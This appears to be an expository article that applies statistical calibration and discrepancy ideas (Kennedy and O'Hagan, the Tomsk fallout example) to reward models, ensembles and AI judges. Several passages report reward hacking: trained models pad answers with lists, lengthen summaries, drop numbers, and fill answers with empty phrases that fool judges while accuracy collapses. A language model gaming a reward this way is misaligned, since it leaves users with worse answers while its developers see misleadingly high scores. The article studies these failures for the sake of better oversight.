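# Treating reward models as emulators with explicit discrepancy from human judgment

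## What reward models, emulators and discrepancy are

A reward model is a learned program that scores the answers of an AI system, usually a language model, roughly as people would. Human judgment is slow and expensive, and training a language model takes far more scores than people could supply. So developers fit a reward model to a limited number of human judgments and use it for the rest of the scoring. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. But the scores contain errors, and training for long enough tends to produce answers that score well only because of an error.

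Statisticians who study computer models of physical systems face a version of this problem. Their simulations often run too slowly for the analyses they want, so they build fast statistical approximations called emulators. The simulations also misrepresent the world in ways that more computing can't fix, and statisticians represent that error with a separate term, the discrepancy. Separating the emulator's error from the discrepancy is useful because the two have different remedies. It is an open question whether the same separation can describe the gap between reward models and human judgment. Few papers connect the two literatures, and most of the connection is still inference.

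### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) summarises the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on good examples of the task. They then use the tuned model to generate two answers to each of many prompts, ask human labellers which answer they prefer, and fit the reward model to the labellers' choices. Finally, reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, adjusts the language model to raise its expected score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only accurate on text that resembles its training data.

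The same scores can also be used without further training. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used up to 64 answers per prompt on a summarisation task. Some developers also use reward models earlier, to select fine-tuning data (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*).

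Turning comparisons into scores takes a statistical model of choice, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden positive strength, and that answer A beats answer B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

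The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The reward model is normally a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses the formula above to derive the training rule, which is to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs. This loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the most influence on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on differences of scores.

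Only differences enter the formula, and both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. Add any function c of the prompt alone to every score and

(r(A) + c(prompt)) − (r(B) + c(prompt)) = r(A) − r(B),

so no predicted preference changes. No quantity of such comparisons can determine c. In the language of statistics, c is not identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the kind collected would still not fix it.

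This shift does no harm when training a single language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a lemma that rewards differing only by such a shift lead to the same best policy under the penalised objective. The shift does matter when people read the scores directly, since a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a piece of code that scores 1. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the general point that scores from different domains can't be meaningfully compared if the training data never compare across those domains. The shift also matters when combining reward models, because two models that agree on every comparison may have different values of c, which makes the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training rule that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

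Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward scale undetermined, but Bradley–Terry sets the unit by fixing in advance how noisy choices are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that if the model must also learn how noisy each judgment is, comparisons alone no longer determine the unit either, and developers need extra labels that compare single answers with absolute thresholds.

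### Reward models and AI judges in 2026

Other methods have partly replaced reward models that return only a number. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge, a general language model given grading instructions, marks each criterion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a training process with no scalar reward models. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the language model itself grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading with only a small set of human annotations.

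Developers still use human preference data, however. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used such data to train a large generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving scores, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a model of this type to compare every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026) relies on an open learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Whether scalar or generative reward models are better seems to depend on size. In the experiments in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved much more as size increased to 32 billion.

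The choice matters less for the question of error than it might seem, because a rubric score from an AI judge is also a cheap substitute for a careful person's judgment.

### A falling ball

O'Hagan's *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (2004) uses "simulator" for both a mathematical model of a real process and the program that runs it. An emulator is a statistical approximation of the simulator. It gives a probability distribution for the output at each input, which indicates how far off the approximation might be. *Definition of Term*, from the documentation of the statistics package mogp-emulator, defines discrepancy as reality minus the simulator's output at its best input.

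Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model* uses a standard teaching example, in which a ball falls from a tower and a simulator of the fall ignores air resistance. With gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared, the simulator's formula gives a fall of 19.6 metres after two seconds and 78.4 metres after four. Suppose each calculation takes a week and nobody has done the one for three seconds. A straight line between the two known values gives an estimate of 49 metres, and a sensible statistician would add a margin of several metres because the true relationship may not be a straight line. The estimate and its margin form a crude emulator. Running the simulator for a three-second fall would give 44.1 metres and remove the emulator's error of 4.9 metres.

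Air resistance slows a real ball. Suppose it falls only 42 metres in three seconds. The discrepancy is then 42 − 44.1 = −2.1 metres. More runs of the simulator would not change the discrepancy, and learning about it requires dropping real balls and measuring how far they fall. The mogp-emulator *Discussion* of discrepancy warns that analysts who leave it out will overfit the simulator to past observations and then predict with too much confidence.

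O'Hagan sets two conditions for an emulator. At inputs where the simulator has already run, it should return the known output with no uncertainty. Everywhere else, it should interpolate plausibly and estimate its uncertainty realistically. In O'Hagan's experience, neural networks typically failed the second condition because they allowed for too little uncertainty. An ordinary reward model is a neural network that returns a single number with no estimate of uncertainty, so strictly speaking it is an approximation rather than an emulator. Developers can get a rough estimate of that uncertainty by training several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and measuring how much their outputs differ.

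### Two ways to map the framework

Carrying these terms over to reward models requires deciding what plays the simulator, and there are two reasonable answers.

The first treats human rating as the expensive function. Each label is one run of that function, the reward model is the emulator, and more labels bring the emulator closer to what raters would have answered. Let x be a prompt together with an answer. The rated judgment, h(x), is the average verdict on x that a given rating procedure would return with unlimited raters. The target judgment, q(x), is the one the reward ought to stand for, such as a careful and informed judgment. Discrepancy is the distance from h to q. The observation that this distance can be large is not new. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) already presented the objective of a real-world task as available only indirectly,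 through the user's intentions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives concrete ways for labels to miss the objective. A labeller working under time pressure may prefer the longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong.

In the second mapping, the reward model is the simulator and human judgment is the reality. A reward model runs quickly, so its scores don't need an emulator. An emulator could still help explore how the scores depend on training settings, because each new setting requires retraining the model. This mapping also suits AI judges better. A prompted judge need not have been fitted to any particular set of ratings, so it is odd to describe it as an emulator of them.

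Published work comes closest to the second mapping. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the true reward as a hand-specified proxy plus a correction learned from human preferences. The correction is a discrepancy term, though the paper doesn't call it one. *LABO* (2026) borrows explicitly from the statistics of computer experiments, with the form f_R(x) = ρ f_L(x) + δ(x), where f_L is a language model's prediction of a laboratory result, f_R is the measured result, ρ is a scale factor and δ is the discrepancy. (The full calibration equation also has adjustable parameters and measurement noise.) However, *LABO* doesn't involve human judgment. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) measures the gap between people's survey answers and those of language models that imitate respondents, but those models don't supply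 rewards.

### One identity for both mappings

The two mappings fit into a single line of algebra. Let r(x) be the score from one reward model, and r̄(x) the average score over many reward models retrained with new random seeds or resampled labels. Then

q − r = (q − h) + (h − r̄) + (r̄ − r).

The inner terms cancel, so this is true for any numbers. It is bookkeeping, and by itself it proves nothing about reward models.

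| Part | Name | What could shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| q − h | rating discrepancy | judgments from people with more time, expertise or means of checking, used to correct the ratings or improve the procedure |
| h − r̄ | shared model error | more ordinary ratings, especially of kinds of answer that the first batch missed |
| r̄ − r | training variation | scores from retrained models, to average; more ratings also help |

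In the first mapping, only q − h is discrepancy, and the other two parts together make up the emulator's error. In the second, r̄ is the simulator's typical output, and the discrepancy is h − r̄ if ratings count as the reality, or q − r̄ if the target judgment does. Shared model error is therefore part of the emulator's error in the first mapping and part of the discrepancy in the second, so a claim about "the discrepancy of a reward model" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the mapping.

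Of the three errors, shared model error is also the one that more data is least certain to reduce. When people's choices follow Bradley–Terry, the usual fitting method recovers the true scores given enough data, a classical result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) restates. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and every retrained model would still have an error even with unlimited ratings.

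All four quantities must be on a common scale before any can be subtracted from another. Bradley–Terry scores are defined only up to an additive constant, so one way to do this is to choose a reference answer for each prompt and set its score to zero. Applying σ to an answer's score then gives the probability that people prefer that answer to the reference.

Here is an invented case. A user asks a medical question, and the answer x is long and confident and wrong on one important point. The reward model gives it r = 2.0, which predicts that 88% of raters would prefer it to the reference. The average over retrained models is r̄ = 1.6, or 83%. With unlimited raters the true share turns out to be 73%, so h = 1.0. Doctors with time to check the facts prefer x only 38% of the time, so q = −0.5. The total error is −0.5 − 2.0 = −2.5, and it splits as

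−2.5 = (−1.5) + (−0.6) + (−0.4).

Averaging over enough retrained models would remove the 0.4. A flawless copy of the raters would also remove the 0.6, but it would still score x at 1.0, above a reference answer that the doctors think is better. Only the doctors' judgments contain information about the remaining 1.5.

The parts can also have opposite signs. Suppose the reward models had all underrated x relative to the raters, with r̄ at −0.5 and this particular model at −0.1. The shared model error would be +1.5, but the total error would be only −0.4. Collecting more ordinary ratings would pull the scores up towards h = 1.0 and move the reward further from the doctors' judgment.

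## Predicting radioactive fallout at Tomsk: the statistical framework

On 6 April 1993, an explosion at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia released radioactive material over the surrounding area. That September, scientists measured from a helicopter how much ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, had settled on the ground. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) used 695 of those measurements to illustrate a method for estimating a simulator's parameters and its discrepancy together. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) describes this framework as perhaps the most widely cited one that gives model error its own term.

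After a release like this, officials have to decide quickly which areas need food restrictions, and they have few measurements to go on. They can interpolate between the measurements or run a simulator. The simulator used for Tomsk was a Gaussian plume model, which represents the release as a cloud that drifts downwind and spreads out in a bell shape. Its inputs include the wind, the stability of the air and the height of the release. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated two inputs as unknown: the source term (the amount of material released) and the deposition velocity (how fast the material settles). Estimating such parameters from observations is called calibration.

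The plume model was good, but Higgins, Burge and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Estimation and Characterisation Techniques for Use during Accident Response (SECTAR)*, found its plume narrower than the real one even after they adjusted its parameters. The two unknown parameters mostly scale the deposition up or down, so changing them can't correct the width, and that part of the error is discrepancy.

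### The equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan's model of a measurement is

z = ρη(x, θ) + δ(x) + e.

- z is the logarithm of the deposition measured at location x.
- η(x, θ) is the logarithm of the deposition that the simulator predicts at x. Here θ stands for the two unknown parameters, also in logarithms.
- ρ is a scale factor. Higgins and colleagues explain that it corrects a simulator whose pattern is broadly right but varies too much or too little. Most later papers set it to 1, according to Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*.
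- δ(x) is the discrepancy at the best value of θ.
- e is noise, drawn independently for each measurement from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance λ.

Because of the logarithms, adding to δ multiplies the deposition. A discrepancy of 0.7 means about twice as much material landed as the scaled simulator output implies.

Both δ and e are gaps between the simulator and the measurements, but only δ varies smoothly from site to site. If the real plume is wider than the simulated one, neighbouring sites on its flank will have similar errors, so a measurement at one site helps predict the next. Noise isn't shared between neighbouring sites like this. Higgins and colleagues show that helicopter passes over the same places gave different readings, mainly because the helicopter flew at different heights.

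### Gaussian processes

To use the equation, a statistician needs a way to describe an unknown smooth function such as δ. Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the property that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The user supplies a mean function, which is the best guess before seeing data, and a covariance function, which determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together.

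A common covariance function is σ² exp(−d²/ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs, σ is the typical size of the modelled function's departures from its mean, and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. For Tomsk, Kennedy and O'Hagan used a covariance function of this type with separate distance scales for the downwind and crosswind directions.

As an invented example, suppose δ has mean 0, σ is 1 and ℓ is 2 km, and a noiseless measurement shows that δ is 0.8 at site A. One kilometre away, the correlation with A is exp(−0.25) = 0.78, so the best estimate of δ is 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.62, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.78²) = 0.63. Four kilometres away, the correlation is only 0.02, so the measurement barely changes the estimate from 0 or the standard deviation from 1.

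Noise weakens the influence of each measurement. If e has variance 0.25, the estimate one kilometre from A shrinks to 0.62/1.25 = 0.50, and its standard deviation grows to 0.72. For many measurements the same calculation uses matrices:

estimate at x = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(y − m)

variance at x = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here y lists the measured values, m holds the prior means, K holds the covariances between measured sites, k(x) holds the covariances between the new site and the measured ones, and I is the identity matrix.

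The framework uses Gaussian processes for two purposes. The first is to emulate η when the simulator is slow, with both x and θ as inputs. If the simulator is deterministic, λ is zero, so the emulator passes exactly through the known runs and becomes less certain away from them, as O'Hagan requires. The second is to provide a prior for δ. This process depends on x alone, and its data are noisy field measurements minus simulator output.

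Collins and colleagues note that the computation needed for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data requires a thousand times as much computation. That would make exact Gaussian processes hard to use on a large preference dataset. Neural networks scale better to large datasets, but Collins and colleagues leave them out of their review because the networks' uncertainty estimates are still less reliable in many practical settings.

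### From runs and measurements to a prediction

The full procedure has five steps. *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (Vaidyanathan, 2014) gives the order in which Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate the quantities.

1. Run the simulator at a limited number of combinations of x and θ, usually spread evenly over the possible inputs.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to those runs. This is the emulator. If the simulator is fast, skip these two steps and use η directly.
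3. Keep the emulator's covariance settings fixed, and use the field measurements to estimate ρ, λ and the covariance settings of δ.
4. For each candidate θ, subtract ρη(x, θ) from the measurements and calculate how probable the remainders are as a smooth discrepancy plus noise. Multiply by the prior probability of θ. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior distribution of θ.
5. For each candidate θ, predict the deposition at a new location by adding the estimated discrepancy to ρη(x, θ). Then average these predictions, giving more weight to the more probable values of θ.

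The uncertainty in the final prediction combines the uncertainty of δ at each θ with the differences between predictions at different values of θ.

To continue the example, let ρ be 1 and suppose the measured value at A is 9.8. With one choice of θ, the simulator predicts 9.0 at A and 8.5 at site B, one kilometre away. The remainder at A is 0.8, so the correction at B is 0.50 and the prediction there is 9.0. A second choice of θ has a larger source term and raises the simulator's output by 0.6 everywhere. The remainder at A is now 0.2, the correction at B is 0.12, and the prediction there is 9.1 + 0.12 = 9.2. The two predictions are close, though they assume very different amounts of escaped material. We often can't tell from the measurements which amount is right, because θ and δ can compensate for each other.

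Step 3 produces single best estimates, which the later steps treat as exact, so the final uncertainty is somewhat too small.

Another question is whether the field measurements should influence the emulator at all. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes work by Liu, Bayarri and Berger in which a fully joint fit pulled the emulator away from the simulator's outputs. Their remedy was to fit the emulator to the simulator runs alone. Reward modelling seems to carry a similar risk, though this is an inference. If developers train one reward model on a mixture of ordinary ratings and a few expert judgments, its scores may match neither group, and the developers won't have a separate estimate of how the groups differ.

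### Prediction errors at Tomsk

The plume program took so little compute to run that Kennedy and O'Hagan treated η as a known function and needed no emulator. The Tomsk results therefore test the discrepancy term but not emulation.

Kennedy and O'Hagan used only 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the 695 measurements to predict the values at 670 other sites. They compared three methods: a Gaussian process fitted to the measurements without the plume model, the plume model with its parameters chosen by least squares, and the full method with both the plume model and a discrepancy. They scored each method by its root mean squared error in log deposition.

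With 10 measurements, the error was 0.75 for interpolation alone, a little over 0.8 for the plume alone, and a little over 0.4 for both together. In ordinary units, Kennedy and O'Hagan report that adding interpolation to the plume reduces a typical error from a factor of about 2.3 to a factor of about 1.5. With 25 measurements, the error was above 0.7 for interpolation alone, 0.66 for the plume alone, and 0.36 for both together. The combination was therefore more accurate with 10 measurements than either method alone was with 25.

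Kennedy and O'Hagan checked the stated uncertainties for the 25-measurement case. For both the combination and interpolation alone, the errors had heavy tails, meaning that very large errors occurred more often than the predicted distributions allowed for. The combination still fitted the data better.

Later tests on the same accident were less favourable to the Bayesian method. Kennedy and O'Hagan developed it further for Higgins and colleagues, who compared it with a plume model whose source term they had simply scaled to fit the measurements. The Bayesian method did slightly better at the edge of the plume, where deposition was below the detector's limit, and slightly worse inside it. Part of the conflict with the 2001 paper is probably due to how errors were scored. The 2001 paper used the logarithm of deposition, so an error of a factor of two counts equally everywhere, while Higgins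 and colleagues used deposition itself, so errors in the heavily contaminated centre count most. They attribute the method's weaker performance inside the plume mainly to its use of logarithms, which gives more influence to the low values at the edge.

It was also hard to show the value of a discrepancy term at Tomsk, because a simple plume model already described the deposits well. After the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, by contrast, hills and changing winds produced a pattern that the plume model could not represent, so there was much more error for the term to correct.

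### Six sources of uncertainty

Kennedy and O'Hagan distinguish six reasons why a prediction from a simulator may be uncertain. This table adds counterparts for reward models, which are inferences by analogy and not from their paper. As before, h is the rated judgment, q is the target judgment and r̄ is the average score over many retrained reward models.

| Source of uncertainty | Counterpart for reward models | Where the counterpart is weak |
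|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty: nobody knows the right θ | The best training settings, or the best instructions for an AI judge | A source term has a true value, but a training setting does not |
| Model inadequacy: the simulator is wrong even at the best θ | q − h if human rating plays the simulator; h − r̄ or q − r̄ if the reward model does | No instrument measures q, and people may disagree about what it should be |
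| Residual variability: the real process varies under the same stated conditions | Raters disagree about the same answer | The disagreement may come from lasting differences in values, which an average hides |
| Parametric variability: some input conditions vary and nobody has specified them | The unknown mix of future prompts and users | Training on the reward changes which answers appear |
| Observation error: the measurement is wrong | A rater misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button | Without repeated ratings, a slip looks the same as a real disagreement |
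| Code uncertainty: nobody knows an output before running the program | The value of h for an answer that nobody has rated | One run reveals η exactly, but one rating gives only a noisy hint of h |

The equation includes most of these sources of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about θ, δ represents model inadequacy, and the emulator of η represents code uncertainty. The term e combines residual variability and observation error. Parametric variability enters afterwards, when the user averages predictions over the conditions that might occur.

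The concept of residual variability applies fairly well to human judgment. Kennedy and O'Hagan define the true value of a varying process as its average under the stated conditions, and h is likewise an average over raters. The definition works for any process with an average, although the average may not be what the user cares about.

The analogy is weakest for parametric variability. A language model in training responds to the reward model's errors, whereas the plume model's errors had no effect on the wind over Tomsk. A distribution of answers that developers collected before training may therefore be a poor guide to the answers that matter later.

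### What reward models lack

A discrepancy function also needs a sensible measure of distance between inputs. At Tomsk, sites a hundred metres apart usually had similar errors, but two medical answers can differ only by the word "not" and deserve opposite judgments. Developers could measure distance using a neural network's internal representation of each text. The smoothness of δ would then be an assumption about that network, with much less support than the assumption that fallout varies smoothly over the ground.

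The bigger gap is the simulator. The plume model supplied the general shape that drifting material leaves on the ground, which wasn't in the measurements. That is probably why just 10 measurements were so informative. The model's parameters also had physical meanings, so Kennedy and O'Hagan could take the prior means from the UK's National Radiological Protection Board. An investigator could also, in principle, check an estimated source term against the amount of material in the plant.

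Adding δ to a reward model is mathematically possible, and Smyl explicitly counts predictors learned from data as models whose error can have its own term. But a reward model's weights don't represent quantities that can be measured separately or looked up, and its form comes from a neural network architecture rather than a theory of how people judge answers. In this respect, it is closer to the interpolation at Tomsk than to the plume model. An AI judge with a written rubric is a partial exception, because it brings knowledge from outside the ratings, and people can read its criteria and argue about their weights. Even so, no physical fact determines the correct weight for politeness or accuracy the way the explosion determined the amount of ruthenium released.

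## Reward model ensembles: what disagreement measures

The spread of scores in an ensemble of reward models serves as a rough margin of error, and it can be wide. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with identical settings, and the models gave very different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this variation may be harmless, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scale. It is harder to tell whether the spread shows how far the scores are from human judgment.

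### Twenty-five reward models per task

Randomness enters a reward model during pretraining of the underlying language model and during fine-tuning on preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two sources. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with their source.

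On new data of the same kind as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size they predicted 71.4% of human choices between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 candidate answers, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. When one model picked an answer, models with the same pretraining also scored it higher than models with different pretraining did, which suggests that models with the same pretraining share some errors.

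Averaging five reward models improved the selection of outputs, and different pretraining seeds helped more than different fine-tuning seeds. For Reddit posts, the summary chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting language model's summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an average over five fine-tuning seeds and 90% for an average over five pretraining seeds. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have had some of the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, as the evaluator. The pretraining ensemble again did best on Reddit summaries, but on the helpfulness task the differences between types of ensemble were not statistically significant.

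Some errors survived in every kind of ensemble. After reinforcement learning on the helpfulness task, about half of the language model's answers contained lists. This happened with the ensemble's average as the reward and with three of its five members used alone. Lists appeared in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this avoided numerical errors.

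Eisenstein and colleagues think this is a general weakness of ensembles. Disagreement among the members is a useful warning for answers close to the boundary between preferred and rejected. But reinforcement learning moves the language model's answers far from that boundary, to places where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement has little effect there because the members mostly agree.

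### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already directly measured the link between disagreement and error. They needed exact answers to compare against, so they replaced the human labellers with a model trained on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they then compared the variance among the members' predictions with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the truth.

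The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for ensembles of three and rose to 0.36 for ensembles of 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. The test was also easy in an important respect, because a single model supplied both the ratings and the truth, so there was no rating discrepancy for the ensemble to miss.

Gleave and Irving also tried using disagreement to decide which human labels to collect. After 4,096 labels, choosing the pairs of summaries on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so summaries with a predicted 70% chance of being preferred won about 70% of the time. An ensemble's probabilities can therefore be right on average even when disagreement among its members is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. Gleave and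 Irving suspected that the members were too similar because every member was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

Ensembles aren't the only way to get a margin of error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods:

- an ensemble of small networks that all use the output of one fixed language model;
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter the language model's behaviour throughout;
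- dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the score moves;
- a Bayesian final layer, which calculates the uncertainty of a single model from a formula.

Each method gives a range for every score, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two answers don't overlap. The comparison uses a public benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences, rewarding confident correct predictions and penalising confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small networks on one of three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. *RewardUQ* also warns that developers often forget to fix the zero point of each ensemble member's scale, which needlessly inflates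 the spread.

The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning to isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so it is less relevant to the errors that matter most here. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues looked alike on ordinary test data and diverged only on the answers that optimisation selected. A good result on a fixed benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method would have given any warning about lists.

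An ensemble can fail even when its members come from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics problems with AI judges as the only source of reward. The reward was high when a judge gave a high probability of "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the answers filled up with empty phrases about the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four language models from different developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned to use phrases that most of the judges accepted.

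### The geometry of disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. Take a panel of J judges, which may be reward models or AI judges, scoring answers to the same prompt on a common scale. Judge j gives answer x the score

r_j(x) = q(x) + ε_j(x),

where q is the target judgment and ε_j is the judge's error. Ignore any constant that a judge adds to all the answers, since it can't change which one wins. Each error then averages zero over the possible answers. Suppose every judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ.

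Write ε̄ for the average of the J errors, which is the error of the panel's average score. Its variance is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(ε̄) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²)/J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Disagreement, D, is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's average. The target q is the same for every judge, so it cancels, and D depends only on the errors. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the average squared distance from it. If two judges are wrong by 3 and 1, for instance, (9 + 1)/2 = 2² + 1². Taking expectations over answers gives σ² = Var(ε̄) + E(D), and therefore

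E(D) = σ² − Var(ε̄) = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The judges' errors on one answer form a vector with J components. The part along (1, 1, …, 1) is the error they share, and the perpendicular part is their disagreement. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of these two parts add up to the squared length of the whole vector.

With four judges and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges |
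|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.08 |

The effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as that of J judges whose errors have correlation ρ. As ρ rises, the judges agree more but their average becomes less accurate. Adding more judges of the same kind helps only a little. At ρ = 0.5, even the average of an unlimited number of judges would have half the error variance of a single judge.

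In practice σ² is also unknown, which makes disagreement even harder to interpret. A disagreement of 0.375 among four judges is consistent with ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1. It is also consistent with ρ = 0 and σ² = 0.5, where the error variance of the average is 0.125, and with ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 5, where it is 4.625.

These results can be translated into the three-part split of a reward model's error, although Afrin and Shihab don't do so. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u_j. Averaging over J judges divides the variance of u_j by J and leaves c unchanged, and disagreement depends only on u_j. For an ensemble of retrained reward models, u_j is training variation, r_j − r̄, and c is r̄ − q, which combines shared model error and rating discrepancy. Disagreement therefore estimates training variation and contains no information about shared model error or rating discrepancy.

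*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result about training. Suppose developers train a language model optimally against the average of n reward models, drawn independently from the same training process. As n grows, the quality of the language model's answers approaches what training against r̄ would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is the best possible outcome if r̄ equals the true reward, but otherwise the language model learns the errors in r̄, however large the ensemble.

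The shared part of the discrepancy, c, also depends on what developers vary between ensemble members. If every member starts from the same pretrained model, that model's peculiarities are part of c. If the members start from five different pretrained models, some of those peculiarities move into u_j, where averaging reduces them and they show up as disagreement. This would explain why Eisenstein and colleagues benefited more from varying the pretraining seed than from varying the fine-tuning seed. But all 25 of their reward models for each task had the same architecture and learned from the same labels.

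### Why scores alone can't reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab's proof that the shared error is not identifiable takes three lines.

1. Let g(x) be any function that averages zero over the possible answers, and define q′ = q + g and ε′_j = ε_j − g.
2. Then q′ + ε′_j = q + ε_j = r_j, for every judge and every answer.
3. The two descriptions give identical scores but differ in their shared error by g, so no calculation on the scores can tell them apart.

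In the invented medical example, the average score over retrained models was 1.6. A target of 1.6 with no shared error would produce that average, and so would a target of −0.5 with a shared error of 2.1. Retraining more models would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not distinguish the two cases.

There are two ways around the proof. One is to assume something about the structure of the errors. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues that Afrin and Shihab cite, recovers quality from scores alone if its model of the shared influences on the judges is right. The other is to use evidence from outside the panel.

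### Two anchors

An anchor is an outside measurement of the target judgment, such as a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. Anchors have errors of their own. Let a₁ = q + η₁ be the anchor's score and R the panel's average score. The gap between them is

R − a₁ = ε̄ − η₁.

If the anchor's error is independent of the panel's, the variance of this gap is Var(ε̄) + Var(η₁). The same η₁ enters every judge's comparison with the anchor, so it looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. A single stronger AI judge is often used as the anchor, and if its errors are independent of the panel's, the panel will seem worse than it is.

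Afrin and Shihab's correction uses a second anchor, a₂ = q + η₂, and averages the product of the two gaps:

E[(R − a₁)(R − a₂)] = Var(ε̄) − E(ε̄η₁) − E(ε̄η₂) + E(η₁η₂).

If the anchors' errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the panel's errors and with each other, the last three terms vanish, leaving the error variance of the panel's average. In a simulation with four judges and ρ = 0.5, the true value of this variance was 0.625. When each anchor's error had a variance of 1, the single-anchor estimate was 1.626 and the two-anchor estimate was 0.623. Afrin and Shihab built the independence into the simulation, so it checks the algebra but doesn't test whether the assumptions hold in practice.

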